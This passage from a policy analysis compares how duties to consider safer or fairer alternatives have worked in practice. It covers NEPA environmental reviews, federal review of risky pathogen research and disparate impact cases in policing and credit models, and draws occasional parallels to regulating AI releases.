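### What happened between proposal and decision

The most detailed study covers logging in national forests. In *The national environmental policy act's influence on USDA forest service decision-making, 1974–1996*, Kaiser (2006) collected environmental documents describing 568 alternatives across 118 proposed timber harvests. For each harvest, she compared the option the Forest Service first proposed with the one it finally chose.

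The Service chose its original proposal in 45% of cases. It did so 59% of the time when it wrote only a short environmental assessment, but 21% of the time when it wrote a full impact statement. The changes were mostly good for the environment. On average, the original proposal would have cut 89% as much timber as the largest option for the same site, while the final choice would cut 80% as much. The Service also moved away from logging in areas without roads, and spread its harvests over more land so it could cut less heavily in each place.

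Kaiser concludes that review had little short-run effect. Members of the public could appeal against a timber sale, and appeals took up the Service's time and money. She argues that the Service anticipated appeals by proposing more logging than it expected to carry out, then made concessions that left it with roughly the harvest it had wanted. Its record on appeals fits this account. People appealed against 30% of the sampled decisions from 1974 to 1986 and 51% of those from 1992 to 1996, but the share of appeals that the Service lost fell from 57% to 20%.

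The evidence also fits a more favourable account. Officials may have learned what the public objected to and designed better harvests, so the Service lost fewer appeals because its plans had improved. Kaiser herself found that the proposals were more than decoys, and she thinks the published documents helped improve environmental protection in the long run. Her data start in 1974, four years after NEPA took effect, so they cannot show how much the Service would have logged without the law.

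The government's own assessment, the Council on Environmental Quality's 1997 study *The National Environmental Policy Act*, relied on the opinions of 11 groups of people who knew the law well, including federal officials, state agencies, businesses, academics and campaigners. The Council surveyed some groups and met others. It called the law a success because it had made agencies examine the consequences of their actions and listen to the public. But participants said that agencies often made decisions before hearing from the public, and that the process usually started after the important choices had been made. The Council acknowledged that agencies had spent millions of dollars and years of work on documents with "little effect on decision-making".

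The Council oversees the law it was judging, and people who have built careers around a procedure may overrate it, so its criticisms are more persuasive than its praise. It did cite some specific successes. James Watkins, a former energy secretary, told Congress that NEPA had helped him resist pressure to choose the wrong technology for making tritium, a material used in nuclear weapons. The Energy Department also changed a plan for underground tanks of radioactive waste during a review and saved about $435 million. These examples show that a study can change the mind of an official who wants to use it, but the Council selected them as examples of good practice.

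One of the Council's cases shows the difference between having to study alternatives and having to adopt a less damaging one. Connecticut's transportation department spent 12 years on the environmental impact statement for a 12-mile expressway and still preferred the expressway. NEPA left the state free to reject the alternative of widening the existing highway. But the expressway would fill 77 acres of wetlands, so the state also needed a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers under wetlands rules that forbid a project if a practicable alternative would do less damage. The Corps refused the permit in 1989, partly because the state could widen the highway instead.

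### Time, cost and lawsuits

A full environmental impact statement took an average of 4.5 years between 2010 and 2017, according to government figures cited by Ruple and Race (2020) in *Measuring the NEPA Litigation Burden*. Half took less than 3.6 years, but a quarter took more than six. Estimates of the usual cost range from $250,000 to $2 million. Some of the delay comes from waiting for money, other permits and political agreement rather than from the review itself.

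Ruple and Race estimate that federal agencies carry out about 51,300 environmental reviews a year, of which only about 1% are full environmental impact statements. Nearly 95% apply a categorical exclusion, and about 5% are short assessments. Having to write the equivalent of a full statement for every release could put a frontier developer several generations behind, but doing so for one release in a hundred would hardly slow it down.

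Ruple and Race also examined 1,499 federal court opinions from 2001 to 2013 and found that only about one review in 450 led to litigation. They conclude that critics have exaggerated the burden of lawsuits. But that average understates the risk for large projects, because it includes tens of thousands of routine exclusions that almost nobody challenges. Adelman and Glicksman found that plaintiffs filed roughly 60 cases a year over full statements, while agencies published about 513 draft and final statements a year. If half were final, there was roughly one lawsuit for every four final statements. A developer planning a contentious project would reasonably expect to be sued.

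Agencies that spent less time on their reviews faced more lawsuits. Thorough reviews may satisfy opponents or protect agencies in court, or the agencies that spent less time may handle more controversial projects.

Opponents now have less chance of winning in court. *Recent NEPA Case Law (2025)*, by Danko, Hernandez and Wagner, reviews that year's federal appeals court decisions. Agencies won 11 of the 12 cases decided after the Supreme Court's May ruling on the Utah railway, and partly won the other. The year's totals imply that agencies won outright in only 11 of 19 cases before the ruling. These numbers are small, and opponents' later cases may have been weaker.

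Nine of the year's appeals concerned the choice of alternatives, and agencies lost on that point only once. In that case, the Bureau of Land Management had used full development of an Alaskan oil field as the standard for its alternatives, then approved a plan that fell short of it without properly explaining why. Challengers who win may still not stop a project. In the three 2025 appeals that dealt with remedies, the judges found errors but left the agencies' decisions in place.

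### Changes made before there is a document

Environmental review may have many of its effects before anyone publishes a study. In *The Effect of NEPA Outside the Courtroom* (2009), the environmental lawyer Michael Gerrard, who has long experience of preparing impact statements, draws on that work and believes the statements most affect "the people who write them, not the people who read them".

In what he calls the near miss effect, a project team starts a review and discovers that its plan would trigger another law. It might learn, for example, that the site includes a wetland it would need a permit to fill. If it finds out early enough, it can move the building. The tourniquet effect comes from the threshold for a full statement. If only one or two harms are serious enough to require one, the agency can reduce those harms and write a short assessment instead. Ruple and Tanana (2020) say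 in *NEPA at 50* that much of modern practice consists of showing that a project falls below the threshold, often after changing the project.

The requirement can also change who works for an agency. Legal Planet's *Can NEPA change agency decisionmaking?* points out that an agency full of dam engineers has to hire fisheries scientists if it must study how its dams affect fish. The new staff may care more about fish and argue for them at meetings. But the article also warns that an agency might put off useful work, such as thinning a forest to prevent fires, because the project would require a full statement.

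These effects are hard to measure because successful changes leave little evidence. Suppose 100 agencies each plan a project that would need a full statement. Because of the rule, 60 redesign their projects so that they don't need one, and 20 give up. The other 20 write the statement, and two of them switch to a less harmful alternative. A researcher who reads only the statements will conclude that review changed 10% of projects, when it changed or stopped 82 of the 100.

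The 20 projects with statements are also likely to be those whose harm can't be reduced cheaply, so studying alternatives would affect them least. Forest Service officials may have caused the opposite error by exaggerating their first proposals, because comparing those proposals with the final decisions would make the review look more effective than it was.

Interviews can provide some of the missing evidence, but people may not remember which of several pressures made them change a plan years ago, and they have reasons to make themselves look good. A better study would compare similar projects on either side of a threshold, or before and after a rule took effect. It would need records of early designs, which agencies seldom keep in a form that outsiders can use. AI developers often keep records of their training runs and tests, so a regulator that started collecting them before it imposed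 a duty could learn much more about the duty's effects.

### Four pathogen projects

The record of the P3CO framework for risky pathogen research is much shorter. The framework allowed funding only if no equally good, safer method existed, so on paper it was much stricter than NEPA. If the agency funding the research judged that a project was likely to involve an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen, it sent the project to a review group at the Department of Health and Human Services.

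The group reviewed only four projects, according to *Research Reviews*, from ASPR, the part of the department responsible for preparing for health emergencies.

| Project | Referred | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How H7N9 bird flu spreads through the air | 2018 | Approved with changes |
| How bird flu viruses spread between mammals | 2018 | Approved with changes |
| Part of a network of influenza research centres | 2019 | Enhanced-pathogen work refused, the rest funded |
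| Not published | 2024 | Enhanced-pathogen work refused, nothing funded |

Scientists had judged the first two projects worthwhile in 2013, before the government paused funding for this kind of work in 2014. The review group found no feasible, equally effective method of answering the same questions at less risk. It recommended changes to increase the benefits and reduce the risks, and the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases made these changes a condition of the grants. The institute released the money in 2019, more than four years after the pause began.

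For the other two projects, the group found the work on enhanced pathogens unacceptable as proposed. ASPR does not say whether a safer method was available or whether the group thought the risks too great, so the alternatives condition may or may not have been the reason for the refusals. The 2019 decision separated the dangerous work from the rest, much as a regulator might let a company release an AI model without one risky capability. But the remaining research may not have answered the questions that the refused work was meant to address.

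Evans would have predicted the two approvals, but they are too few to confirm his complaint that the condition was too weak. The review group clearly influenced the projects it saw, refusing the riskiest part of two and changing the terms of the other two.

A bigger weakness may have been that so few projects reached the group. Federal agencies fund thousands of studies of infectious disease, and the funders decided which ones needed review. The health department's inspector general reported in 2023 that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) had not referred an EcoHealth Alliance grant that supported work on bat coronaviruses in Wuhan. NIH had concluded that the research was not reasonably expected to create an enhanced pandemic pathogen, so the outside experts never considered the grant. Some scientists may also have avoided review by choosing safer experiments, which would be a success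 for the framework, but there is no way to count those cases.

### From a test of methods to a ban

The government had planned to replace the framework with a broader policy in May 2025. Just before that policy took effect, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292. The order called for a stricter policy and paused funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a pathogen or toxin more harmful in certain ways. The White House science office approved the new policy on 20 July 2026, according to ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

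The new policy bans federal funding for research that could produce any of seven outcomes. Clemson University's *New U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists several of them, including making a pathogen spread more easily, weakening the protection of vaccines and recreating an extinct pathogen. Cobb's *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (2026) explains that earlier rules relied on a limited list of pathogens, but the new policy depends on the possible consequences of the research. An independent body will review projects that might fall under the ban. ASPR says a federally funded research centre will run this body, which should reduce the old framework's reliance on funders to oversee their own grants.

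For the banned research, the government has replaced something like an alternatives test with something like an absolute limit. According to the policy (U.S. Government, 2026), the benefits do not outweigh the risks in some clear cases, and nobody should do that research "in any circumstance". A scientist who wanted to do it would apparently gain nothing by proving that no safer method exists.

Critics think the categories are vague. The Chinese news site Huxiu quotes one of them, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Lipsitch has long supported stricter oversight, but he fears that the policy could be either too permissive or too strict. The article also reports that 40 projects paused in 2025 will stay paused. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Researchers who break the rules could lose their federal funding and be barred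 from new life-science grants for up to five years.

The policy was due to take effect in mid-November 2026, according to Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026), so it is too early to judge its results. Federal policy also generally does not cover privately funded research beyond the rules for certain listed pathogens and toxins, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). This leaves a large gap, because companies that pay for their own experiments have no federal grants to lose.

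### How often claimants win with an alternative

In discrimination law, the people harmed have to bring the case, and they usually lose. The law professor Michael Selmi found in *Was the Disparate Impact Theory a Mistake?* (2006) that plaintiffs won about a quarter of disparate impact cases in federal trial courts and a fifth on appeal. Stacy Seicshnaydre found in *Is Disparate Impact Having Any Impact?* (2013) that plaintiffs had succeeded in 18 of 92 appeals over 40 years of housing cases.

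Those figures cover every step of a claim. Wins that depend on a less discriminatory alternative are much rarer, partly because few cases get that far. Many plaintiffs fail to prove a disparity or its cause, and others win earlier because the employer cannot justify its practice.

Black and Hispanic police officers in Bridgeport, Connecticut, won a challenge to the city's exam for promotion to sergeant in 1991 because a less discriminatory alternative was available. The trial court accepted that the exam was related to the job, but it found that the city could have treated candidates with similar scores as tied and used other factors to choose between them. A federal appeals court agreed. Unlike most alternatives, this one cost the city almost nothing and used the same exam, so nobody had to prove that a new one would work.

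Officers elsewhere have been less successful. Chicago officers wanted the city to promote some sergeants on merit rather than exam scores, but an appeals court ruled against them in 2006 because the city had no system for judging merit when it made the promotions. In Memphis, officers persuaded a trial judge that better alternatives existed, but an appeals court overturned the ruling in 2014 because the officers had not proved that their alternatives were as valid as the city's process and less discriminatory.

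Even a promising claim can take many years to resolve. In 2005, Black police officers in Boston sued over a hair drug test that they said produced false positives more often for Black people. They suggested giving urine tests to the few officers who failed the hair test. In 2016, an appeals court ruled that a jury could find this a suitable alternative. The city paid $2.6 million to settle in 2023, 18 years after the officers sued.

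The small number of wins does not prove that the law has had little effect. Employers may have dropped bad tests to avoid lawsuits, and a count of judgments leaves out settlements. As with environmental review, the cases that reach a decision are probably those in which the practice was hardest to change or the parties disagreed most about the facts.

### What lenders found when they looked

Credit models provide better evidence that alternatives exist, because an analyst can build the alternatives. In January 2025 the CFPB reported that its examiners had tested models used by credit card lenders and found worse results for Black and Hispanic applicants. The bureau's data scientists then used freely available software to build alternative models that appeared to reduce the gaps while predicting about as well. Some of the original models used more than 1,000 pieces of information about each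 applicant, and the examiners doubted that lenders had checked whether the models needed all of it.

Most lenders keep their own searches secret, often on their lawyers' advice, so the public cannot tell how often they find a better model or whether they adopt it. The online lender Upstart is the main exception.

In 2020 a campaign group, the Student Borrower Protection Center, requested loan quotes from Upstart for invented borrowers who were identical except for their college. A graduate of Howard University, a historically Black institution, would have paid nearly $3,500 more over five years than a graduate of New York University. Upstart disputed the group's methods but reached an agreement with it and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund to let the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax examine its model. The firm published four reports between April 2021 and March 2024.

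Relman Colfax found that the model approved Black applicants at a significantly lower rate than white applicants. It then found fairer models, which led to the dispute over how much less accurate an alternative could be.

The monitor proposed calculating the range in which the original model's true accuracy probably lay, and accepting an alternative whose accuracy fell inside it. A range was needed because measured accuracy depends on which borrowers happen to be in the test data. The court in Bridgeport similarly would not let the city treat small differences in score as meaningful.

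The approach is sensible when nobody can tell whether the alternative is really worse, but it makes the tolerance, ε, depend on the amount of data. If a model predicts correctly for a share p of n borrowers, the 95% range is roughly

p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Suppose Upstart's model were right 90% of the time and an alternative 89.7% of the time. In a test with 10,000 borrowers, the margin of error would be 0.6 points and the alternative would qualify, but with a million borrowers the margin would shrink to 0.06 points and it would fail. A lender with little data would therefore have to accept a larger loss of accuracy than one with a lot, even though a given loss would matter just as much to its business.

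Upstart could reasonably object that a difference in accuracy too small to measure in a test can still cost a lender money over thousands of loans. But the company did not propose a limit that would have settled the dispute. A better rule would base the limit, ε, on what the lost accuracy costs, then require enough test data to detect a loss of that size.

Upstart could refuse the alternative with little consequence because it had agreed to the review voluntarily. State enforcement has had greater consequences. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations by the Massachusetts attorney general that it had failed to test its models for disparate impact and had used the average default rate at an applicant's college to help decide on loans. The settlement also required Earnest to set up a system for testing its models, but not to prove that no fairer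 model existed.

### Duties, reviewers and the price of refusing

The three areas differ in what the law required, who checked, and what happened to someone who turned down a safer or fairer option.

| | Environmental review | P3CO framework | Discrimination law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | Study alternatives | Use no riskier method than the question requires, or lose funding | Adopt an alternative that meets the standard |
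| First reviewer | The agency proposing the project | The agency funding the research | Usually the employer or lender, if anyone |
| Outside check | A court, if someone sues | A government panel, if the funder refers the project | A court, if someone sues |
| Price of refusing | None if the study is adequate, otherwise mostly delay | Loss of federal money for the risky work | Back pay or damages and a court order, but claimants rarely win |

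Making the duty substantive was not enough to change many decisions. For decades, Title VII has required employers to adopt suitable alternatives, but a worker must first find one and prove that it works. The P3CO panel could refuse funding, but it reviewed only four projects. In both areas, most decisions received no outside review.

The reviewer's access to information also mattered. Upstart's monitor and the CFPB's examiners could study the models, and both found alternatives that ordinary borrowers could not have found. The monitor had no power to make Upstart switch, and Upstart kept its model. The examiners did have power over lenders, at least until the bureau abandoned disparate impact. The Army Corps was in a similar position in Connecticut, where it had the state's impact statement and the road could not go ahead without its permit. That requirement helped make the road the clearest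 case here of an alternative stopping a project.
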